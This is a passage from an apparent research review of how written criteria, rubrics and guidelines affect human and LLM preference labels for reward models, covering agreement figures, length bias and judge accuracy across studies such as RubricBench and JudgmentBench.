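Annotators weigh mistakes by their effect instead of counting them. In the guideline's example about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England and gets both right. In the walking tour example, the two hundred steps would count against response B under correctness, because the prompt asks for a tour that suits elderly visitors. B's headings could help it only under clarity, which is lower on the list.

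The order of the criteria constrains annotators less than it appears to, because overall helpfulness comes first and includes all the other ratings plus anything else the annotator finds relevant. An annotator who likes long answers can rate them as more helpful and so rank them higher. Formatting also counts separately under the guideline, where a major difference in readability and formatting is enough for a "much better". If a reward model trained on these labels favours headings, that preference is partly a result of NVIDIA's instructions.

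Annotators' written reasons offer a rough check on the priorities. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found words related to correctness in 49% and to length in 31%. The length figure is high for a criterion that should usually have no direct effect, but the length words include "detailed" and "thorough", which can also describe a complete answer. Length words appeared in 38% of the reasons for code, where annotators were also told to check for sufficient comments. Wang and colleagues think this instruction explains the difference. If so, the guideline affected at least the reasons people gave, although the code annotators were also different people judging different tasks.

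### A strict verdict and its cause

A project can also use one strict test for every item. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of AI agents operating computers and phones, and had people judge whether each agent had completed its task. The labels are passes and fails instead of preferences. An answer that the agent didn't obtain or verify through the computer counts as a fail, even if it is correct. Without this rule, annotators might disagree about lucky guesses, and some would pass an agent for sounding confident.

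Three annotators independently reviewed the recording of each run, including every screenshot and action. When they passed a run, they rated its efficiency and how well its actions matched the task. When they failed one, they tagged the errors responsible, such as those in perception, memory or planning. Unanimous verdicts were final, and two senior reviewers discussed split verdicts.

The tags record why a run failed, but annotators add them after deciding that the run failed. The tags are also broad. The one for reasoning and planning errors appears on 86% of the failed runs. An annotator who failed a run based on a general impression could probably still find a tag that fits.

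### A criterion for each pair

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) varies the criterion from one comparison to the next. Its benchmark covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students, who also co-wrote the paper, wrote the criteria in full sentences and discarded the unusable ones. All three then independently labelled each pair under its criterion, with the option of calling the two responses equivalent.

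They removed 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific. For the walking tours, "prefer the route along the river" would be too specific, because it more or less identifies the winner. They removed another 15% because they couldn't agree on the label, which left 3,725 of about 6,000 items. Only 77% of the items had an acceptable written criterion, so the three colleagues failed to reach a consensus on about a fifth of the pairs that had one.

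The paper gives two accounts of when the annotators wrote the criteria. According to the main text, they worked from the prompt, but under the annotation guideline in the appendix, they first examined both responses and then described how they differed. The annotators therefore probably saw the responses before writing the criteria, and could have chosen a winner before writing the criterion that justified it.

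The protocol lets annotators write several criteria for one pair, and the winner can differ by criterion. For example, a flat walking tour might win on accessibility, while a longer one wins on the number of sights. A criteria-conditioned reward model has to use the criterion to predict the winners of such pairs correctly.

### Rubrics before scores

A rubric can also come before any comparison of responses. For Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, the starting point was a set of Chinese legal questions with reference answers, to which about 30 language models wrote responses. Huang and colleagues then built 1,331 preference pairs in four steps:

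1. People with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, using the reference answer, the requirements of the task and their own knowledge of the law.
2. A program or a language model scored each response from 0 to 100. For predicted prison sentences, the program subtracted one point for every month of error. For open-ended questions, the language model applied the rubric.
3. The team paired responses whose scores were clearly apart. The chosen response had to beat the rejected one by at least 10% and rank in the top half.
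4. Law students compared the two responses using the rubric, and the team kept only the pairs on which they agreed with the automatic scores.

One of the published questions is how a government agency should deal with a company that doesn't pay a fine. The rubric requires the answer to include a written demand, a surcharge of 3% a day capped at the original fine, and an application to a court within three months. The rejected response presents the steps as a neat numbered list but omits the 3% rate. The chosen response is a plain paragraph that gives the rate and the cap. An annotator without the rubric might well have preferred the list.

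If two responses satisfied the rubric about equally, the law students could choose between them based on another serious fault. They could also report rubric items that seemed wrong. For long writing tasks, they also saw the language model's reasons for its scores. In a blind re-check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed on 96% of the writing tasks but only 65% of the analysis tasks. These figures rest on few pairs, and people who have read the same reasons for a score may agree because of them, even if the reasons are wrong.

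In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language models scored long research reports using rubrics from existing benchmarks. The team then formed groups of two to four reports on the same question, with lengths within 10% of each other, excluding web addresses. This leaves little difference in length for annotators or reward models to favour. It does more to rule out a length shortcut than an instruction to ignore length, because it doesn't depend on compliance.

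Three annotators, each with a doctorate or studying for one, ranked every group. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after they discussed their differences, and the team discarded any group on which they still disagreed. Discussion can correct misreadings of a report or a rubric item, but it can also lead annotators to defer to the most confident person, which would raise agreement just as much.

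The choice of rubric also affects which report is chosen. In one pair about training small language models, the chosen report covered items worth 10 of the rubric's 18 points, and the rejected report covered items worth 6. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to which side of a technical debate each report emphasised, so the rubric's weighting largely decided the comparison.

### Choosing the label first and the reason afterwards

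Annotators who cite a guideline may have chosen the label first and looked for a matching guideline afterwards, and the finished record does not show which came first.

Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, call this an annotation shortcut and propose guideline-centred annotation to prevent it. Annotators receive a list of guidelines that doesn't mention the labels. They record which guidelines apply to each item, and a table they can't see converts the guidelines into labels. Researchers can later change the table to get new labels without having the data annotated again.

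A study of guideline-centred annotation tested the method on 200 sentences from news articles, which annotators classified as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines. Two people chose labels in the usual way, and two others recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence without seeing the labels. The usual method gave slightly higher agreement on the labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 on the first hundred sentences and 0.62 on the second, compared with 0.46 and 0.58 for guideline-centred annotation. The guideline-centred method also took longer, at about 150 minutes per hundred sentences compared with 60.

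The two annotators who spent extra time recording guidelines chose different ones for 115 of the 200 sentences, but they still gave the same label in 66 of those cases. In 58 of the 66, they had no guideline in common. A project that stored only labels would have counted all 66 as agreement. The annotators who used the usual method also reported that they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

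Hiding the labels makes the shortcut harder but can't rule it out, because an annotator who reads a guideline about expressing a personal opinion can probably guess that it leads to the label "subjective". The study also used single sentences, not preference pairs. To adapt the method, a project could ask annotators whether each walking tour has steps, resting places and accurate directions, then apply a rule to their answers to choose the winner.

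### Labels computed from separate judgments

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule, with language models as the annotators. Its dataset is also called LegalRewardBench but is unrelated to the Chinese one. It contains 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with six sets of retrieved passages. Only three of the six sets include the passage that answers the question. Four language models answered each question with each set of passages, producing 2,400 responses.

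An LLM judge first decided whether each response attempted an answer, declined to answer or was unusable. For attempted answers, it then judged in separate steps whether the response was supported by the passages, correct and complete. A fixed hierarchy, not the judge, then chose between two responses. It compared them on whether they attempted an answer, then on support, correctness and completeness, and the first difference decided the label. If the passages didn't contain the answer, a response that declined ranked above one that attempted an answer, regardless of the other criteria.

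Under this hierarchy, a fully supported answer that reaches the wrong conclusion ranks above a correct answer with one unsupported side remark. Not everyone would accept that, but the order is explicit, so anyone who disagrees can change it and recompute the labels from the same judgments.

To test how much the labels depended on the judge, Franzone and colleagues had four language models judge all 2,400 responses. When they rebuilt the pairs from the independent judgments, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. The other 7.1% presumably became ties or otherwise lost a clear winner. The low reversal rate suggests that the procedure is stable, but the test compared language models only with each other, and LLM judges tend to make the same errors.

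The fixed rule didn't stop length from correlating with the labels either. A refusal can be a single sentence, so when the passages lack the answer, the preferred response will often be the shorter one. Franzone and colleagues identified differences in response length as a key bias in their data and added length-balanced pairs to counter it. This is the case described in the theory, where a reward model learns to use a spurious feature even though the labels are correct.

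### Agreement, cost and discarded pairs

The published agreement figures range widely, and so do the ways in which projects produced them.

| Project | Agreement | What the project removed |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | Weighted kappa 0.890, after filtering | Outlying ratings, and pairs with an "invalid" vote or a wide split |
| Omni-Reward (Jin and colleagues) | Alpha 0.701 | 23% for unusable criteria and 15% for conflicting labels |
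| Chinese legal pairs (Huang and colleagues) | 79% between two people, or 84% without ties | Pairs on which the human and automatic preferences differed |
| Research reports (Liu and colleagues) | 63%, then about 85% after discussion | Groups without a consensus |
| Victorian legal pairs (Franzone and colleagues) | 91.7% of winners preserved across LLM judges | Ties, which made up 2,380 of 3,600 comparisons |

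The figures in this table can't be used to rank the protocols, because the projects used different measures. Even two raw percentages can have different baselines. Chance agreement on a ranking is one in two for two reports, one in six for three and one in 24 for four, and the research reports include groups of all three sizes.

The annotators differ too. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement rate between its researchers and crowdworkers, while OpenAI's 73% is the rate among contractors who were screened partly for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers. Different annotators can also use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, people from one vendor labelled the general, science and code prompts and mostly gave clear preferences. People from a second vendor labelled the multilingual prompts, and their combined ratings clustered around a tie. Both groups had the same main guideline, but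 Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

Discarding pairs on which annotators disagree raises reported agreement even if nobody judges any better. If three annotators labelled every pair by tossing a coin, all three would match on about a quarter of the pairs, and a project that kept only those would report perfect agreement. Real annotators do much better than chance, but the same selection inflates their figures. Projects also select pairs before annotation. Huang and colleagues kept responses whose scores were at least 10% apart, whereas Liu and colleagues excluded reports more than 10 points apart on one benchmark and 30 on the other. For this reason alone, people would probably agree more on Huang and colleagues' Chinese legal pairs.

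Criteria can contribute to this selection. If annotators can't write a clear criterion for a pair, the pair is probably hard to judge, and Jin and colleagues would have discarded it. The remaining labels may then be more accurate on average, even though no annotator changed a choice. That can be useful to a developer who wants clean data, but it leaves a reward model untrained on the difficult cases. Sun and colleagues kept many of their difficult cases in a test set of 284 recordings, mostly ones on which their annotators had disagreed. The best AI judge scored below 70% on it, and the average judge scored 52%.

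Discarding ties has another drawback, because in the hotel experiments by Moya and colleagues, ties helped a model ignore irrelevant features. NVIDIA publishes pairs with an average rating of zero but doesn't use them to train its reward models, and Franzone and colleagues drop ties altogether.

The time figures are just as hard to compare. Human verification of the Chinese legal pairs took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes per pair kept, not counting the time spent writing the rubrics. OSReward took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes per recording kept, which covers three annotators, the senior review and another check of the hard cases. Both averages include time spent on items that the teams later discarded. Neither measures how much time the criteria added.

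Only Ruggeri and colleagues had separate groups annotate the same items under two protocols. Each protocol had only two annotators, so differences between the annotators could explain the gaps in agreement and time. Both groups also worked from written guidelines, so the study compares two ways of using criteria and has no group that worked without them.

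## Experiments with human annotators

An experiment can separate the effect of written criteria from the effects of recruitment and filtering by giving comparable annotators different instructions for the same items. Ideally, some annotators would label preference pairs with criteria and others without, and the researchers would check both sets of labels against an independent standard.

Most published experiments don't isolate the effect of explicit criteria on how accurately people judge pairs of responses. They use single items instead of pairs, or measure agreement instead of accuracy, and the main experiment on expert work changed the judging format along with the criteria. The Skywork-Reward-V2 project compared several human annotation setups, but judged them by how well the resulting reward models performed, not by the accuracy of the labels.

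### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

Some of the clearest evidence that written instructions change labels comes from hate speech annotation. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

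| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators. It was low in the first group because chance agreement was already about 67%, which implies that annotators chose one of the two labels roughly four times out of five.

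Annotators given the short definition agreed no more than those who followed their own feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views. A project that defines "helpful" in a sentence may therefore get the same labels as one that doesn't define it at all. The experiment doesn't show which part of the longer guidelines increased agreement, such as the examples or the rules for difficult cases.

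It also measured agreement, which doesn't show whether the labels became more accurate. If a company wants its own content policy applied, the guidelines are the standard and consistent labels are much of what it needs, but 20 people can still misread a policy in the same way. The annotators also labelled single posts, and a guideline that helps them identify hateful posts may not help them decide which of two responses is better.

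Preference labels may also start from a higher level of agreement than hate speech labels. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, slightly less than the personal-judgment group on hate speech. But their Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, about twice that group's, because chance agreement was lower. Kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. Detailed guidelines would therefore have less room to raise agreement here than they did for hate speech.

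Zhang and colleagues had two experienced annotators use rubrics to label 100 preference pairs from RubricBench. The annotators agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time when people had written the rubrics, but only 61% of the time when the language model Gemini had written them (chance would give 50%). A poor rubric can therefore make competent annotators inaccurate. The study had no group without a rubric, so it can't show whether a good rubric improves on ordinary judgment. The human-written rubrics and the reference labels also came from the same benchmark, so the 92% may partly reflect how well they match each other.

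### Lawyers with and without rubrics

Expert-written rubrics can also produce poor results. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting counterarguments to a brief. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 items for each task. The rubrics awarded points for content, structure and style, and subtracted them for faults such as invented material.

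Legal work seldom has a known correct ranking, so the researchers constructed one. They instructed the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. For each answer, the instructions set the same level for six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic. However, the "correct" ranking is based on the intended levels, which some answers may not have matched.

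For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level. Under the rubric method, the lawyer scored all three answers separately. Under the comparison method, the lawyer saw each of the three pairs and chose the better answer, with no rubric and no option to declare a tie. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

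| Measure | Free comparison of pairs | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Rate at which the higher-level answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlations overstate how accurate individual lawyers were, because Yang and colleagues calculated them after pooling all the judgments on a task, about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison were independent and had a 67% chance of being right, the majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling doesn't help a rubric in the same way if its average scores don't follow the intended order. The win rate is a better guide to the accuracy of a single label, and the gap in win rate was about 13 percentage points.

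The rubrics did badly partly because most of their items didn't distinguish between the answers. In about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, both answers received the same number of points. When an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one on a single criterion, the excellent answer earned more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. For example, an item that awards points for mentioning a filing deadline gives two memos that mention it the same score, even if one explains the deadline better.

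Different rubrics might have done better. Yang and colleagues checked 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities used to construct the levels, but most of those matched completeness. The rubrics may therefore have missed much of the difference in judgment and nuance.

### How much of the advantage was length

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, so a lawyer could have matched the intended order almost every time by picking the longer answer.

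To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked lawyers to judge some of their earlier pairs again. The team kept the excellent answer but replaced the weaker one with a new version longer than the excellent answer. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the original weaker answer had 600, the team aimed for 1,400 words in the new version. Twelve lawyers completed 300 of these comparisons, and the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

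A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is half the drop, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%. The model also assumes that reversing the lengths changed nothing else. The longer replacements may have covered more of the law, and a lawyer who preferred one for that reason wasn't necessarily biased.

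With length balanced, the model predicts that the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% achieved with rubrics in the main experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from only 12 lawyers and nobody rescored the new answers by rubric. Still, much of the apparent advantage of free comparison may come from answer length, which developers don't want a reward model to learn to reward.

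The size of the length difference mattered little. The higher-level answer won 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest gaps in word count and 65.7% of those with the largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is. The lawyers' quicker decisions could also reflect this kind of shortcut.

### What the LLM graders did

Yang and colleagues gave the same work to eight language models, and all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing pairs than by applying the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the higher-level answer in 89.0% of direct comparisons, but its rubric scores favoured that answer only 46.5% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%.

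Deductions explain much of GPT-5.4's poor result with the rubrics. On average, it awarded more points to excellent answers than to intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 versus 1.9), which more than cancelled the gain. Without deductions, the excellent answers outscored the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Longer answers may have given the model more text in which to find faults. The lawyers' rubric results, by contrast, hardly changed when Yang and colleagues removed the deductions.

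### Format and criteria changed together

The lawyers who used a rubric scored answers one at a time, while those without one compared pairs. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the rating format.

The labelling format can itself affect how much annotators agree. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that experts making aesthetic judgments agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they scored items individually. When scoring, some experts gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and others as much as 81% of the time. Choosing between two items avoids this difference.

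JudgmentBench therefore doesn't test criteria shown before a pairwise choice, which is how a labelling project for reward models would normally use them. Testing this would require another group of lawyers to read the rubric and then compare the same pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest this use of rubrics for future work.

### The same criteria, a different question

People applying the same criteria can also produce different labels depending on how the question is asked. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals.

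One group of crowdworkers said whether each of three features was present in an item, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker ticked any of the features. Another group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their decision. The researchers used 2,000 images or texts in each setting and collected 20 labels per item from each group.

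Judging violations directly and filling in a checklist of features should logically give the same result, but the checklist produced more violations in every setting. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Workers who judged violations were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Telling the checklist group what the features were for, such as deciding whether a meal was healthy, didn't remove the difference.

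Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a decision could harm someone. They also found no significant difference between verdicts given before and after workers assessed the features. This is mildly reassuring about annotators who choose a label first and a reason afterwards, although a three-feature rule leaves little room for elaborate justifications.

The difference also affected classifiers. Those trained on the checklist labels matched people's direct verdicts less accurately and predicted too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with 20% to 40% label noise added to the training data.

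A preference dataset could have a similar problem. Franzone and colleagues computed the winner of each legal pair from separate judgments about support, correctness and completeness. Annotators who used the same criteria to choose a winner directly might have picked differently. Neither method is always more accurate. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdict as the standard because they want machines to reproduce human judgment, but the checklist would work better for a tour company that wants to exclude every route with steps. The benefit of the doubt may also matter less for preference pairs, because choosing the better of two tours doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

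### Criteria that change during grading

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people with experience building software on language models chose their own. They graded a model's attempts to extract well-known people and other entities from tweets, while a tool called EvalGen turned their criteria into automatic checks. Most accepted some criteria the tool suggested and added one or two of their own.

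Many participants then changed their criteria as they read outputs, which the study calls criteria drift. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns.

Criteria drift can lead a single annotator to apply conflicting standards. They might reject an output at the start of a session that they would accept at the end, even though the criterion still has the same name. To stay consistent with earlier grades, one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, which made the labels less accurate.

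Participants could also agree on a criterion's wording but mean different things by it. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One participant meant that the model shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted Nike extracted without the symbol. The automatic check tested only for the symbol, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

Annotators given several criteria may not judge each one separately. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) merged separate criteria for chatbot answers into a few general impressions. For example, they treated depth as a sign that an answer was well grounded. They also relied on length and the number of references. Explicit criteria therefore do not guarantee that annotators will ignore surface features the criteria leave out.

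The EvalGen study had only nine participants, who had at most 40 minutes each and judged single outputs. Nobody tested whether their revised criteria were better. The study argues that more time might not settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. Standards can also shift between rounds of a project. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrected for such changes before testing whether a second set of AI-generated research ideas was better than the first.

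Criteria written in advance can anticipate most of the weaknesses that reviewers later find. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), researchers prepared rubrics before scientists had seen any of the AI-written papers they were to review. The rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses that the scientists later identified, though the pipeline that applied them agreed with the scientists on only about 80% of these. Coverage was lower for papers that attracted more criticisms. In another part of the evaluation, the criticisms that the rubrics missed or misjudged were mostly subjective, such as a complaint that a paper didn't tell a story.

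One participant in the EvalGen study recommended making everyone look at 20 examples first. A labelling project could follow this advice by drafting its criteria, trying them on a small sample of pairs and revising them before the main labelling begins. It would then have to relabel or discard the sample. The final criteria would still be response-blind for all the other pairs.

### Labels without a preference behind them

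Some annotators may have no preference that a criterion could clarify. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot. They divide annotators' responses into four types and propose a different remedy for each. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses, and show one person's scores for the same response on different occasions.

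| Type of response | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms it on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the way the question is asked, and interpret the answer cautiously |
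| Measurement artefact: the task or the reading of it failed | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt | Correct the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference: the person holds a real view, perhaps still unsettled | 63 and 85 for agreement with a statement about insurrection leaders | Use it for training, with methods that allow for different values |

The examples come from 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical response differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent ratings. The wider set contained 683 near-identical pairs, each rated by a single person, and the scores differed by that much in about 20% of them.

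They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Annotators who were more inconsistent than average rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than other annotators did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

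The inconsistency therefore doesn't simply average out, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. For example, someone who rates nearly every prompt as extremely harmful will appear consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this filtering would produce better reward models. They also accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than rating an abstract quality, especially when one response is clearly better.

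To detect weak preferences, they recommend repeating some items in later sessions, rewording items without changing their meaning, varying the order, and checking whether each person takes a consistent position across related items. They say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain it. If cost is a concern, they suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative.

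An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will pass every consistency test, even if the project meant "informative". Detailed written guidelines could correct this misunderstanding. They could also stabilise a constructed preference by stating which consideration should decide the choice.

A project's purpose determines whether criteria can make up for a missing preference. Röttger and colleagues distinguish between prescriptive annotation, in which people apply a specified standard, and descriptive annotation, which records their own beliefs. An annotator can check a walking tour's route for steps without having an opinion about walking tours. But if the project is meant to learn what visitors value, telling annotators what to prefer would defeat its purpose.

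### Tacit expertise and auditing

Experts may recognise qualities that they can't fully put into words, such as the persuasive force and strategic judgment that Yang and colleagues mention in legal work. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) suggests that experienced teachers may apply implicit criteria before or alongside a marking rubric, and cites studies in which markers varied substantially even with detailed criteria. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes research showing that experts notice the underlying structure of a problem where other people see its surface. Restricting experts to a checklist could therefore discard much of the knowledge that the project is paying for.

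JudgmentBench only weakly supports this view. If tacit expertise explained why free comparison did better, its advantage should have grown with experience. But lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the answer from the higher quality level in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with at least 20 years did so in only 55.7%. Free comparison's advantage over rubric scoring was 19 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second. The senior lawyers may have been less accurate, or they may have applied better standards than the ones used to construct the quality levels, but their choices alone don't show which.

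The main argument for writing standards down is that a preference label doesn't record the annotator's reasons, so a reviewer can't examine them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares annotators to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Courts, however, have procedures for reviewing and correcting judges' decisions.

To measure how annotators use this freedom, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o decide which response in a pair each principle favoured. They looked at pairs in which at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other. Human labels contradicted this consensus in 28.9% of these pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, the figure was between 14% and 20%, depending on the question annotators had answered.

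Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators weren't instructed to follow the principles, and GPT-4o could have misapplied them. When GPT-4o served as an annotator, it contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, but it was largely agreeing with its own earlier judgments. Some of the human labels may have been mistakes and others may have had good reasons, but the datasets don't record enough to tell which. Buyl and colleagues therefore call for future datasets to document annotators' rationales. Röttger and colleagues also argue that written guidelines let outsiders examine and challenge the standard behind a dataset.

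Written criteria don't eliminate personal judgment. As *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out, annotators still have to interpret each principle and decide which one takes priority. In the data Buyl and colleagues examined, principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of response pairs, and in many others none of the 21 principles favoured either response.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* proposes structuring and calibrating expert judgment instead of relying on intuition alone. For preference pairs, experts could apply written criteria but be allowed to overrule them if they record why. Reviewers could then check how often experts overruled the criteria and whether this usually favoured the longer response.

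## Experiments with language models as annotators

A language model can label the same pair twice, once with a rubric and once without, with no memory of its first answer. Researchers can therefore keep the judge, the responses and the labelling format fixed and change only the criteria. In most of the experiments below, a judge's "accuracy" means its agreement with existing human labels.

### One judge, three sources of criteria

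Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench for this comparison. It contains 1,147 preference pairs from existing datasets, covering chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote a rubric without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged the two versions and kept only the criteria both annotators agreed on.

Each LLM judge then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself from the prompt, and with the human-written rubric. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

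| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Average | 50.4% | 56.2% | 82.6% |

On average, a judge gained about 6 points from writing its own rubric and another 26 from using a human-written one. The judge followed the same checklist procedure with both kinds of rubric, so the 26 points must come from the content of the criteria. The 6-point gain is harder to interpret because it could come from the criteria or from working through a checklist before deciding, which a judge without a rubric did not do.

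Extra computation didn't make up for poor criteria. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled 4 rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32, and rounds of revision didn't help either. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with just two items picked at random from each human-written rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

### Pairs chosen to mislead the judge

DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% without a rubric, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This is largely because of how Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs. They kept a pair if the prompt had complex or unstated requirements, if the reasoning in the responses contained errors that the final answer could hide, or if the worse response looked better on the surface, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. The two walking tours would qualify, since the one with the steps is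 twice as long and has the headings.

A judge that favours long answers will do worse than chance on such pairs. The prompt for judges without a rubric already included a general instruction not to let length influence their decision, which evidently wasn't enough.

The selection also makes the benefit of a rubric look larger than it would be in an ordinary dataset. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the better response also looks better, and 40% of the time when it looks worse. A good rubric raises the second figure to 85% and leaves the first alone. On a benchmark made up entirely of misleading pairs, the rubric adds 45 points. In a dataset where only 30% of the pairs are misleading, it adds 13.5. (These numbers are invented, and not every pair in RubricBench is misleading in this way.)

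Results on broader benchmarks suggest that the caution is warranted. *Support Vector Rubrics* tested GPT-OSS-120B as a judge on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, three general benchmarks for reward models. The judge averaged 87.0% across their categories without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it had written itself. The paper attributes the drop to the judge replacing a sound overall judgment with criteria that were no more precise. The tests included no human-written rubrics, so they don't show whether good criteria would help on ordinary pairs, where a judge that is already right 87% of the time has less room to improve.

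Even on RubricBench, the benefit of self-written rubrics isn't stable. *Support Vector Rubrics* includes a rerun of the benchmark with five judges, which averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with their own. Zhang and colleagues found that writing a rubric raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40.2% to 46.7%, but in the rerun the same model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.8%. Differences in prompts or answer processing could explain the discrepancy, and either would be large enough to hide the effect of a self-written rubric. Human-written rubrics have a much larger advantage, which also appeared in the rerun.

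### A rubric that reverses the right verdict

One prompt in RubricBench asks for generic Java code that converts "all the cases" of SQL, the standard query language for databases, into queries for MongoDB, a database that works differently. No reasonable program could do this. Response A gives a partial converter but claims it handles everything. Response B says full coverage isn't feasible, then offers code for a limited set of queries.

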